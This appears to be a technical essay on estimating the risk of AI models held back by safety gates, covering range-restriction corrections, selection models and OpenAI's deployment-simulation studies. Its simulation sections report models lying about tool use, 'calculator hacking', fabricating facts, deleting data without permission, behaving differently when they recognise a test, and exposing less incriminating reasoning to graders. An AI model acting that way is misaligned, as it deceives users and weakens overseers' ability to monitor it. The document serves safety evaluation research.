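The predictions in the table differ by 11 percentage points at a score of 55 and by 32 percentage points at a score of 30. How far an analyst can extrapolate depends on how noisy the test is and how smoothly risk changes with the score.

Models that score just above and just below the pass mark are similar because test scores are noisy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) report in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that randomness in a model's answers can move a benchmark score by 1 to 3 points between runs, even with identical prompts. A model that scored 58 might have scored 61 on another run. The incident rate among models that barely passed is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk of held-back models within about 3 points of the mark, provided enough models barely passed to calculate a rate. The models must also have been tested with the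 same set-up, because a change in the software that runs the test can shift scores by more than 5 points.

Further below the pass mark, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. One check is to leave out the lowest-scoring released models, fit the curve to the rest, and see whether it predicts the ones left out. If the curve fails 10 points beyond the data it was fitted to, nobody should trust it 10 points below the pass mark. Success is weaker evidence, because risk could still jump at a lower score. For example, models that score below 40 might be able to carry out a cyberattack without human help, and data from models scoring above 60 would not reveal this.

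Kozodoi and colleagues could check such predictions in lending because their data, unusually, included loans that the lender had approved at random. They found that testing a correction on previously accepted customers gave misleading results, and that filling in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants improved prediction only modestly.

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), an earlier study of such a sample, indicates how large the gap can be. A German lender gave loans to 1,967 people without scoring them, and their default rate was 1.7 times that of the customers it had accepted in the usual way. The lender normally accepted about 69% of applicants. If the unscored borrowers were typical applicants, those it would normally have rejected defaulted at about 3.2 times the accepted group's rate, since 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 3.2 is roughly 1.7. The ratio for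 AI models could be quite different.

Where experts almost always reach the same decision, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating that decision as the outcome instead of extrapolating. They tested the idea on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. In a partly artificial version of the data, in which confident dismissals were always correct, a model trained only on investigated calls did not generalise to the dismissed ones, but adding the experts' decisions fixed this.

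For AI models, the equivalent is to assume that every clear failure would have caused an incident. In the example, this gives 6 incidents from the clear failures, and the logistic curve adds about 1 from the narrow failures. The total of about 7 is higher than the true 5, which may suit a cautious regulator. But because the method assumes that blocking the clear failures was right, it can't show whether the gate is too strict.

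### Why a good test can look useless

Checking a safety test by comparing released models' scores with their behaviour in the field will usually make the test look worse than it is. Psychologists who study hiring and university admissions call this range restriction. The people selected all have fairly high scores, so the remaining differences in score explain little of their later performance.

The effect is easiest to measure with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Let *ρ* be the correlation between test score and safe behaviour among all candidates, and *r* the correlation among released models only. Let *u* be the standard deviation of scores among released models divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. Then

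*r* = *ρu* / √(1 + *ρ*²(*u*² − 1))

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, *ρ* is 0.60, and the developer releases the safest-scoring 75% of models. Removing the bottom quarter reduces the spread of scores to *u* = 0.73, and the formula gives *r* = 0.48. If the developer releases only the top 25%, *u* is 0.49 and *r* falls to 0.35. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in behaviour that the test appears to explain. This share drops from 36% to 23% in the first case and 12% in the second, even though the test is equally good in both.

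Thorndike's Case II correction, named after a psychologist who set it out in 1949, reverses the calculation. With *U* = 1/*u*,

*ρ* = *Ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

For the 75% gate, *U* is 1.37, and a correlation of 0.48 among released models becomes 0.60 again.

Developers should be cautious about dropping a test just because its scores fail to predict incidents among released models. If a test stopped every dangerous model, there would be no incidents for its scores to predict. A developer that then dropped the test would start releasing the models the test had stopped. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt long ago called the underlying mistake a "time-honoured fallacy", and that many studies of admissions tests still report correlations without correcting them for selection.

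A test that looks weak under range restriction may really be weak, since a true correlation of zero stays at zero after selection on the score. With 30 released models, the observed correlation can also differ greatly from the true one by chance. An observed correlation of 0.48 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.72. Correcting both ends for range restriction gives 0.20 to 0.81, so the test could be poor or excellent.

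### What the correction assumes

Case II requires a linear relationship, so that an extra point on the test goes with the same improvement in behaviour at every score. It also requires constant variance, meaning that models scatter equally widely around the line at all scores. The developer must also have selected models on the score alone, a condition that Le and Schmidt (2006) emphasise.

The first two conditions cannot hold exactly if the outcome is whether an incident occurred. A straight line eventually predicts a risk below 0% or above 100%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so it changes with the risk, from about 0.05 when the risk is 5% to 0.25 when the risk is 50%.

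Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, tested multiple imputation as an alternative to Thorndike's formula for yes-or-no outcomes. They simulated groups of 500 applicants, deleted the outcomes of those who were not selected, and tried to recover the original correlation. Their method fits a logistic regression to the selected cases, uses the predicted probabilities to fill in each missing outcome at random, repeats this 20 times, and averages the results. Unlike Thorndike's formula, it also estimates the success rate among all applicants.

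Imputation was generally more accurate, although both methods underestimated the correlation when only 10% of applicants were selected. The simulated outcomes followed a smooth curve very close to the one the regression assumed, which favoured imputation by making it fairly safe to extend the curve below the cutoff. The researchers excluded samples with fewer than five successes or five failures among the selected cases, so they would have excluded the forty-candidate example, which had only 3 incidents.

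Most AI gates also break the third condition, because they combine several tests with other considerations. If the log contains all the scores, a multivariate correction can account for how the tests vary together, but not for reasons that nobody recorded. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* used this kind of correction for medical schools that select on both school grades and an entrance test.

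### The dispute over overcorrection

Some psychologists now think their field has overcorrected its estimates of how well hiring tests predict job performance. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined decades of research on these tests and lowered the estimated correlation with job performance by 0.10 to 0.20 for most methods.

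They mainly object that researchers took a correction factor from studies of job applicants and applied it to studies of existing employees. The employees had usually been hired on some other basis, such as an interview, so their test scores still varied widely. If interview and test results correlate at 0.5, hiring the top 30% of interviewees reduces the standard deviation of test scores by only about 10%.

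Researchers also made the mistake of calculating *U* from the proportion of people selected. In data from 174 American colleges, the average college offered places to 62% of applicants. If colleges had selected only on SAT scores, *U* would have been 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2 because they also selected on other grounds.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected to what they read as advice against correcting for range restriction in studies of existing employees, and pointed to settings where the restriction would be substantial. Sackett and colleagues replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they endorse correction when the necessary information is available. Their concern was with reviews of many studies, because the individual studies often don't report how employers chose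 the staff. They also consider the settings Oh and colleagues describe to be uncommon.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, point out that comparing selected workers with the whole national population, instead of with recent applicants for the same job, also causes overcorrection. They conclude that the necessary correction is now minimal in about 75% of cases, and that old estimates go out of date as the applicant pool changes.

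*Predictive Validities* (2009) accuses test researchers of preferring corrections that make their tests look better. It cites a report on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The report's writers corrected for range restriction but dismissed a separate downward correction that had produced impossible negative values. A developer defending its own safety tests would be tempted to do the same.

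The dispute matters less for a developer with a full release log, because it can calculate *U* directly from the scores of released and held-back models. Suppose a developer releases 75% of its candidates and finds a correlation of 0.48 among them. If it assumed that scores alone decided the releases, it would use a *U* of 1.37 and correct the correlation to 0.60. If cost and usefulness also influenced the releases and *U* calculated from the log is 1.1, this version of the formula gives 0.52, although selection on cost and usefulness may require a further correction. The developer should compare models that were subject to the same version of the gate, for the reason that Steel and Fariborzi give. Outsiders with truncated data can't calculate *U* because they don't have the held-back models' scores.

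### Lucky passes and repeated attempts

Because test scores are noisy, high scorers tend to be slightly worse than they look and low scorers slightly better. This is regression to the mean. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. If the reliability is known, the best estimate of a model's true score, under standard assumptions, is

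average score + reliability × (observed score − average score)

If the average score is 60 and the test's reliability is 0.8, a model that scored 80 has an expected true score of 76, and one that scored 40 has an expected true score of 44. Released models will therefore tend to behave somewhat worse in use than their test scores suggested, even if they have not changed. Anyone who compares test results with field rates, as OpenAI has done, needs to allow for this effect before attributing worse behavior to new users or concealed faults.

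A regression of incidents on recorded scores already includes this effect if every score was produced in the same way, but that may not be the case. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that developers run the same evaluations many times before a release, partly to choose which saved version of the model to publish. If five versions are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of their five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The score of a held-back model that was tested once is not inflated in this way, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

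Submitting a harmful model repeatedly can raise its chance of passing a safety test. A model with a 10% chance of passing each independent try has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

Suppose that 20% of candidates are harmful, and that on each independent try a safe model passes 90% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time. If each model has one try, 2.7% of the models that pass are harmful. If each has up to five tries, 9.3% are. A model that fails four times and then passes without any changes has a probability of over 99% of being harmful, because a safe model would hardly ever fail four times in a row. The analyst should therefore use the number of failed attempts as well as the final score to predict risk.

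The tries may not be independent. Giving an unchanged model the same questions again may produce nearly the same answers, which would keep its chance of passing close to 10%. Retraining a model specifically to pass those questions can push the chance well above 41%. To allow five independent tries and keep a harmful model's chance of passing at least once at 10%, a developer has to make the test strict enough that such a model passes each try only 2.1% of the time. A stricter test would also fail more safe models, so it may be better to average the scores from all attempts on the same version, or to use new questions each time.

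## Running unreleased models on recorded conversations

Unreleased models have no record of real-world outcomes, but a developer can approximate one more closely by running them on real conversations instead of test questions. In deployment simulation, a candidate model answers messages that people sent to an earlier model, and the developer measures how often its replies show misbehavior. No user sees the new replies, so the developer can do this even with a model it never intends to release.

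Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company, compared forecasts with how models behaved after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
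2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the graders, which are instructions telling another AI model how to spot each kind.
5. Count how often the graders flag the candidate's replies. That rate is the forecast.
6. If the developer releases the model, run the same graders on its real conversations and compare.

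Freezing the measurement matters because a change in it can look like a change in the model. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly check its simulation-based forecasts of GPT-5.5's behaviour because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

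The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, once they had improved the simulation. They looked at what the released model had done only after making these revisions.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content uses "challenging prompts", real messages that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed the test, so the test predicted no change. With smaller changes included, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27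 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

Simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently about a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

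That simple forecast proved hard to beat. The researchers had predicted that simulation would do better overall, but the data did not support this. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse. Four of the categories show how mixed the results were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
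|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The score measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast rate *p*, with *K* flagged replies among *N*, it is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and lower is better. Common kinds of misbehaviour carry most of the weight, and fabricated facts alone tipped the overall result against simulation. OpenAI has its own doubts about that category. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it suggested that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms there. That makes the defeat less decisive, though it would be unfair to drop a category only after seeing that the method did badly on it.

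The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while giving the impression that it ran a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the released model produced 35.2, so the forecast was 21 times too low. A developer relying on it would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled. The automated search in step 3 did better. It would have found calculator hacking before release if it had been run on GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. The researchers knew of no other new form of misalignment in these four releases, so the evidence for the search comes from one case.

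Simulation beat the "same as last time" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Splitting the results this way favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong where the rate changed, and nobody knows in advance which categories will change. Still, if a developer holds a model back because it is very unlike its predecessor, the predecessor's rates are probably a poor guide, and simulation is more useful.

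### Errors from the environment and errors from the prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for instance if a search tool responds differently. It can also be wrong because people write different things to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 again on conversations that its own users had started after release:

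forecast / actual rate = (rate on old users' prompts / rate on own users' prompts) × (rate on own users' prompts / actual rate)

The first ratio on the right is the error from the prompts and the second is the error from the environment. These errors can cancel out. If the old prompts halve the rate and a faulty environment doubles it, the forecast will look perfect.

With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between their software for generating replies and ChatGPT's.

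A held-back model has no users of its own, so its developer can't calculate the error from the prompts. The developer can still estimate the error from the environment by running the current public model on that model's own past conversations. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. It then compared the simulated rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next candidate, with GPT-5.5's simulated rates instead of its real ones, so that flaws affecting both would cancel. The same idea gives a corrected forecast for a held-back model:

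forecast = current model's real rate × (candidate's simulated rate / current model's simulated rate)

Suppose the current model misbehaves in 30 of every 100,000 real replies but 20 of every 100,000 simulated ones. Its real rate is 1.5 times its simulated rate, so if the candidate misbehaves in 40 of every 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 60 of every 100,000 real ones. This correction fails if the simulation distorts the two models' behaviour differently, which is likely if one uses tools much more than the other.

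### Simulating an agent's tools

AI agents edit files, run programs and send network requests, so repeating their work with a new model is harder than regenerating a chat reply. Giving an untested model access to live systems could also cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A judge model was given a real and a simulated version of the same work and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. After that, the judge chose the simulation 49.5% of the time, where random choice would give 50%.

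A simulation can fool a judge and still give inaccurate rates of misbehaviour. But when the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on its own past tasks, it misbehaved at close to the real rates. This comparison checks the simulated environment, but it doesn't show whether staff would give a new model the same tasks.

### Simulation with public conversations

Regulators and outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues ran three GPT-5-series models on 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Estimates from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in about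 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with five models and 19 categories. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. These predictions are accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but not to decide whether a model is slightly above or below a limit.

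Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour than for the rest. These include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. But the average error they report across all the misalignment categories, including these six, is only 3.6-fold, so the two figures can't be on the same scale. The finding that WildChat did worse on these six is more believable than the factor of 37, because WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

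Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. Withholding it raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

A regulator could run a held-back model on WildChat if the developer gave it access to the model. This would give a rough estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary chat. The estimate would be a poor guide to Model 2 or any other model used heavily for agentic work.

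### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Using real conversations should reduce it because they lack signs of a test, such as exam-style questions.

Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether GPT-5.2's work came from a test or from real use. The copies classified as tests at least 98.9% of the work from every group of conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for passages about how it was being graded or monitored, and found them in 62–76% of samples from alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure of awareness, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

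This experiment ran GPT-5.2 on its own earlier conversations. A new candidate model has to continue conversations in which a different model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the change in style.

Results for a newer model are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Several models did the original work, so the last figure isn't a clean comparison. OpenAI also found that thoughts about grading or monitoring were almost equally common in real and simulated use, which supports the method.

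Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour in this simulation and Sol 73. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But this excludes only the tasks in which a model stated its awareness. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which the grader relied on. Astra could therefore have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning revealed less.

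### Accuracy checked only on released models

Simulation can predict how often a held-back model would misbehave, but a developer can compare that prediction with real use only if it releases the model. All the public evidence that such predictions are accurate therefore comes from models that were approved for release, which are a selected sample.

The sample is also small, because the 60 forecasts cover only three models, all from one company and one series.

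Forecasts for held-back models could easily be less accurate. A developer might hold a model back because it is unusually capable, relies heavily on tools or seems to hide its intentions. Each of these makes a simulation harder to get right, and hidden intentions would also make the forecast too low.

The gate can also create an error in the opposite direction. Suppose all 40 models in the forty-candidate example would misbehave in 20 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicts 15 for 30 of them and 35 for the other 10, so the average forecast is exactly right. If developers release only models with forecasts below 25, they release the 30 with low forecasts and find that the real rate is a third higher than predicted. They might then raise every forecast by a third, which would move the forecasts for the held-back models from 35 to about 47, even further from the true rate of 20.

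Nobody can tell from released models alone which of these effects is larger, but internal use offers a partial check. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, OpenAI simulated it on staff coding tasks and predicted more severe misbehaviour than from GPT-5.5, such as deleting data without permission. When OpenAI monitored its staff's actual use of Sol, it saw increases of a similar size. A developer could do the same with a held-back model that its staff use every day. The test was fairly easy, though, because some of the simulated tasks came from staff already using an early version of Sol. It also doesn't show how the public would use the model.

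Even an accurate rate of misbehaviour does not give the probability of a serious incident, because most flagged replies do little harm and other safeguards block some before they reach the user.

### Harms too rare for the sample

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations. It would happen about 100 times in a billion real ones.

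Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for it. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern hacking and that all the failures occur there, at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The overall rate is then 1 in 10 million. A million conversations drawn at random would contain 0.1 failures on average, but a million hacking conversations would contain 10. Multiplying the failure rate in that sample by 1% gives the overall rate. The method depends on knowing which kinds of conversation are likely to go wrong. If all the failures occurred in conversations about gardening instead, sampling only hacking conversations would give an estimate of zero.

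Other researchers forecast harmful replies that may be too rare to appear in tests. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate how likely a harmful reply is even if the model never produces it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest such probability in a sample of queries rises predictably as the sample grows. They used this trend to forecast behaviour over up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

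Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 prompts produces a harmful reply once in a million tries, and the most dangerous of 10,000 does so once in 100,000. If the trend continues, the most dangerous of a million prompts will do so once in 1,000. Extrapolating this way has the same weakness as extending a risk curve below a pass mark. If a model misbehaves only in response to something absent from the sample, such as a new kind of tool, the trend will not predict it.

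### Long conversations and new uses

OpenAI's simulations of ChatGPT regenerate one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from regenerating several. But some harms develop gradually. If a model would encourage a user's delusion over 30 replies, regenerating only the thirtieth would miss most of the process, because a different model wrote the first 29. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs separate tests in which simulated users respond to the model. OpenAI designs these conversations to be difficult, so their failure rates don't predict how often the same failures occur in normal use.

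People also change what they ask for when a model improves. Someone who knows that the current model can't break into a well-protected network has little reason to ask it to, so the recorded conversations may contain few such requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. The effect of new requests is probably largest for models furthest ahead of any the public has used.

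The ChatGPT data also exclude people who opted out of having their conversations used to improve models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and software that connects directly to OpenAI's models. Careful criminals have good reason to opt out, so simulated rates of misuse may be too low even for requests that people already make.

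## Selection models for hidden reasons behind release

Predictions from test scores can go wrong when reviewers act on something nobody wrote down. Suppose two candidate models have identical scores, but a tester mentions at the release meeting that one gave oddly evasive answers. The company holds that model back, and the log records only the equal scores and the different decisions. If the tester was right, the released model's record is a poor basis for estimating the other model's risk.

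Economists faced the same problem with wages. A survey records wages only for people who have jobs, and people decide whether to work partly based on what they could earn. Selection models describe the decision and the outcome together. They estimate how strongly the unrecorded reasons for the decision are correlated with the unrecorded causes of the outcome, and use that estimate to correct the predictions.

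### Heckman's two equations

The best-known selection model comes from the economist Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*. In the form given by Kim and Lee (2026), in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, and applied to AI releases, it has a release equation and an outcome equation:

*R* = *γz* + *ε*, and the developer releases the model if *R* is at least 0

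*H* = *α* + *βx* + *v*, which the analyst observes only for released models

*R* is the reviewers' overall inclination to release the model. *H* is the harm the model does in use, measured on a continuous scale such as the logarithm of its rate of harmful replies. The logged features *z* affect release and the logged features *x* affect harm, and the two sets can overlap. The error *ε* contains every reason for release that is missing from the log, and *v* contains everything that makes the model more harmful than its logged features suggest.

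Heckman's model assumes that *ε* and *v* follow a joint normal distribution, which is a two-dimensional bell curve, and that neither depends on *x* or *z*. The scale of *R* is arbitrary, so *ε* has a standard deviation of 1. Under these assumptions *v* equals *σε* plus unrelated noise, where *σ* is the covariance of the two errors. A developer releases a model only if *ε* is at least −*γz*, and the average *ε* above that point is *φ*(*γz*)/*Φ*(*γz*). Here *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve and *Φ* is the area to the left of a point, so *Φ*(*γz*) is the model's chance of release. Therefore

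average *H* among released models = *α* + *βx* + *σ* × *φ*(*γz*)/*Φ*(*γz*)

The fraction is called the inverse Mills ratio. It is 0.11 for a model with a 95% chance of release, 0.42 at 75%, 0.80 at 50% and 1.27 at 25%. It rises as release becomes less likely because an unlikely release requires strong unrecorded reasons in its favour.

If the reviewers' unrecorded worries are often right, *σ* is negative. With *σ* at −0.6 and a 75% chance of release, released models are 0.25 units less harmful than their features suggest (0.6 × 0.42), and held-back models with the same features are 0.76 units more harmful than those features suggest.

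Heckman's insight was that selection bias is a case of omitted-variable bias. A regression of harm on features alone leaves out the last term, so the other coefficients absorb its effect. His remedy has two steps:

1. Using all candidates, estimate how the chance of release depends on *z*. This is a probit regression, which resembles logistic regression but uses the bell curve. Calculate the inverse Mills ratio for each released model.
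2. Using released models only, regress harm on *x* and the inverse Mills ratio. The coefficient on the ratio estimates *σ*.

The predicted harm for a held-back model is then *α* + *βx* − *σ* × *φ*(*γz*)/(1 − *Φ*(*γz*)). An estimate of *σ* near zero suggests that hidden reasons made little difference. The analyst has to correct the ordinary standard errors from the second step, which are wrong partly because the ratio is itself estimated.

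### Incidents that either happen or don't

The outcome in the forty-candidate example is whether a serious incident occurred, and the usual model for such yes-or-no outcomes is a bivariate probit with sample selection. It treats *H* as a hidden level of risk and assumes that an incident occurs if *H* exceeds a cut-off *c*. *G* is the gate's adverse judgement, which is *ε* with its sign reversed, and the developer holds a model back if *G* exceeds *g*. Both *H* and *G* follow standard normal distributions, and *ρ* is now the correlation between them. If *ρ* is positive, reviewers tend to worry more about riskier models.

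Each candidate falls into one of three groups, with these probabilities:

- Held back: P(*G* > *g*)
- Released, with an incident: P(*G* ≤ *g* and *H* > *c*)
- Released, without an incident: P(*G* ≤ *g* and *H* ≤ *c*)

The analyst multiplies the probabilities for all the candidates and looks for the values of *g*, *c* and *ρ* that maximize this product, the likelihood. If the log contains test scores, *g* and *c* vary with them. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Luo, 2019) builds a more flexible method on the same likelihood.

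In the example, developers released 75% of the candidates, so *g* is the point with 75% of the bell curve to its left, 0.674. Of the released models, 10% caused an incident, so 0.75 × 10%, or 7.5%, of all candidates were both released and harmful. For any chosen *ρ*, the cut-off *c* must satisfy

∫ *φ*(*t*) × *Φ*((*ρt* − *c*)/√(1 − *ρ*²)) d*t* = 0.075, with *t* running from −∞ to 0.674

With *ρ* at 0, the integral is 0.75 × (1 − *Φ*(*c*)), so 1 − *Φ*(*c*) is 0.10 and *c* is 1.282. The overall risk and the risk among held-back models are both 10%.

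With *ρ* at 0.6, the square root is 0.8 and the integral has to be solved numerically. It equals 0.075 when the cut-off is 0.906. The overall risk is then 1 − *Φ*(0.906), or 0.1825. Subtracting the 0.075 for harmful released models leaves 0.1075 for harmful held-back ones. Held-back models are a quarter of all candidates, so their risk is 0.1075/0.25, or 43.0%.

| Correlation *ρ* | Cut-off *c* | Overall risk | Risk among held-back models | Expected incidents among the 10 held back |
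|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.382 | 8.3% | 3% | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1.282 | 10.0% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.127 | 13.0% | 22% | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.906 | 18.2% | 43% | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.582 | 28.0% | 82% | 8.2 |

The supposed truth in the example, 5 incidents among the 10 held-back models, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67.

### Why thirty released models can't settle the correlation

Every row of the table fits the data equally well, with a likelihood of 0.25¹⁰ × 0.075³ × 0.675²⁷, because the analyst chose each cut-off to reproduce the same 7.5%. As Chernozhukov and colleagues explain, the data provide two probabilities (the share released and the incident rate among released models), but the model has three unknowns.

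Collecting the same kind of data on a hundred times as many candidates would make the estimates of the 75% and the 10% very precise but would give no information about *ρ*.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. An analyst who is confident that *ρ* lies between 0 and 0.3 can conclude that the risk among held-back models is between 10% and 22%, apart from sampling error. But the evidence for those limits on *ρ* has to come from somewhere other than the thirty released models. Worst-case bounds require no assumption about the correlation, so they are wider.

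### When nobody lists the held-back models

Outsiders usually have truncated data, so they can't carry out Heckman's first step, which compares released models with held-back ones. They have to work with probabilities among released models only:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 1) = P(*G* ≤ *g* and *H* > *c*) / P(*G* ≤ *g*)

The rule for truncated distributions in Greene's econometrics textbook (2010) follows the same principle. It divides the original distribution by the probability of being in the visible part.

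Analysts can sometimes use the scores of released models to estimate how many others were held back. Suppose a developer releases a model if and only if it scores at least 60, and the released models' scores average 71 with a standard deviation of 7.3. If all candidates' scores follow a bell curve, they must average about 66.7 with a standard deviation of about 10, which puts about a quarter of the candidates below 60. This estimate depends on the bell curve continuing below 60, where there is no data to check it.

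An incident rate alone has no distribution whose shape could help with estimation. The outsider has one number, 10%, from which to estimate three unknowns: the overall risk, the release rate and *ρ*. Even if the outsider knew that *ρ* was 0.6, the overall risk would be 14% if developers released 90% of their candidates, 18% if they released 75%, and 26% if they released half. A release rate from a regulator or developer would help, provided everyone agreed on what counts as a candidate. A company that trains many exploratory versions could report a very low release rate by counting them as candidates.

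### A variable that changes release but not risk

The standard way to estimate *ρ* is to find something that affects whether a developer releases a model but has no other link to the model's risk. The assumption that it has no other link is called an exclusion restriction. In their study of British wages, Chernozhukov and colleagues used the income that people would have if they didn't work. When that income is higher, people are less likely to take a job, but employers presumably don't offer them different wages because of it.

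Suppose a developer sometimes lacks the computing capacity to serve a new model to the public. It releases 75% of its candidates when capacity is plentiful and only 50% during a shortage, choosing the ones its reviewers like best. If hidden reasons don't matter, 10% of released models cause an incident in both periods. If *ρ* is 0.6, the rate is 10% when capacity is plentiful and 5.5% during a shortage, because the shortage removes candidates that the reviewers had doubts about. The two incident rates give two equations for the unknowns *c* and *ρ*. Gates that differ in strictness can provide similar information.

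The developer would need more than 500 released models in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 5.5% at the usual 5% significance level.

Chernozhukov and colleagues require a variable that changes the chance of release but not the risk. They also require the correlation between the hidden parts of the release decision and the outcome to stay the same when that variable changes. For AI releases, this means reviewers' judgement must be equally good in both periods being compared.

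Computing capacity is probably the most promising candidate, but it could fail in several ways. Safety tests also use computing capacity, so a shortage may make the reviewers' judgement worse. A developer may also limit use of a released model, giving it fewer opportunities to cause an incident. Shortages affect the largest models most, so the log must include model size if size affects risk. A developer could avoid some of these problems by recording each model's use and using only unexpected shortages that begin after testing has finished, such as those caused by a late delivery of chips.

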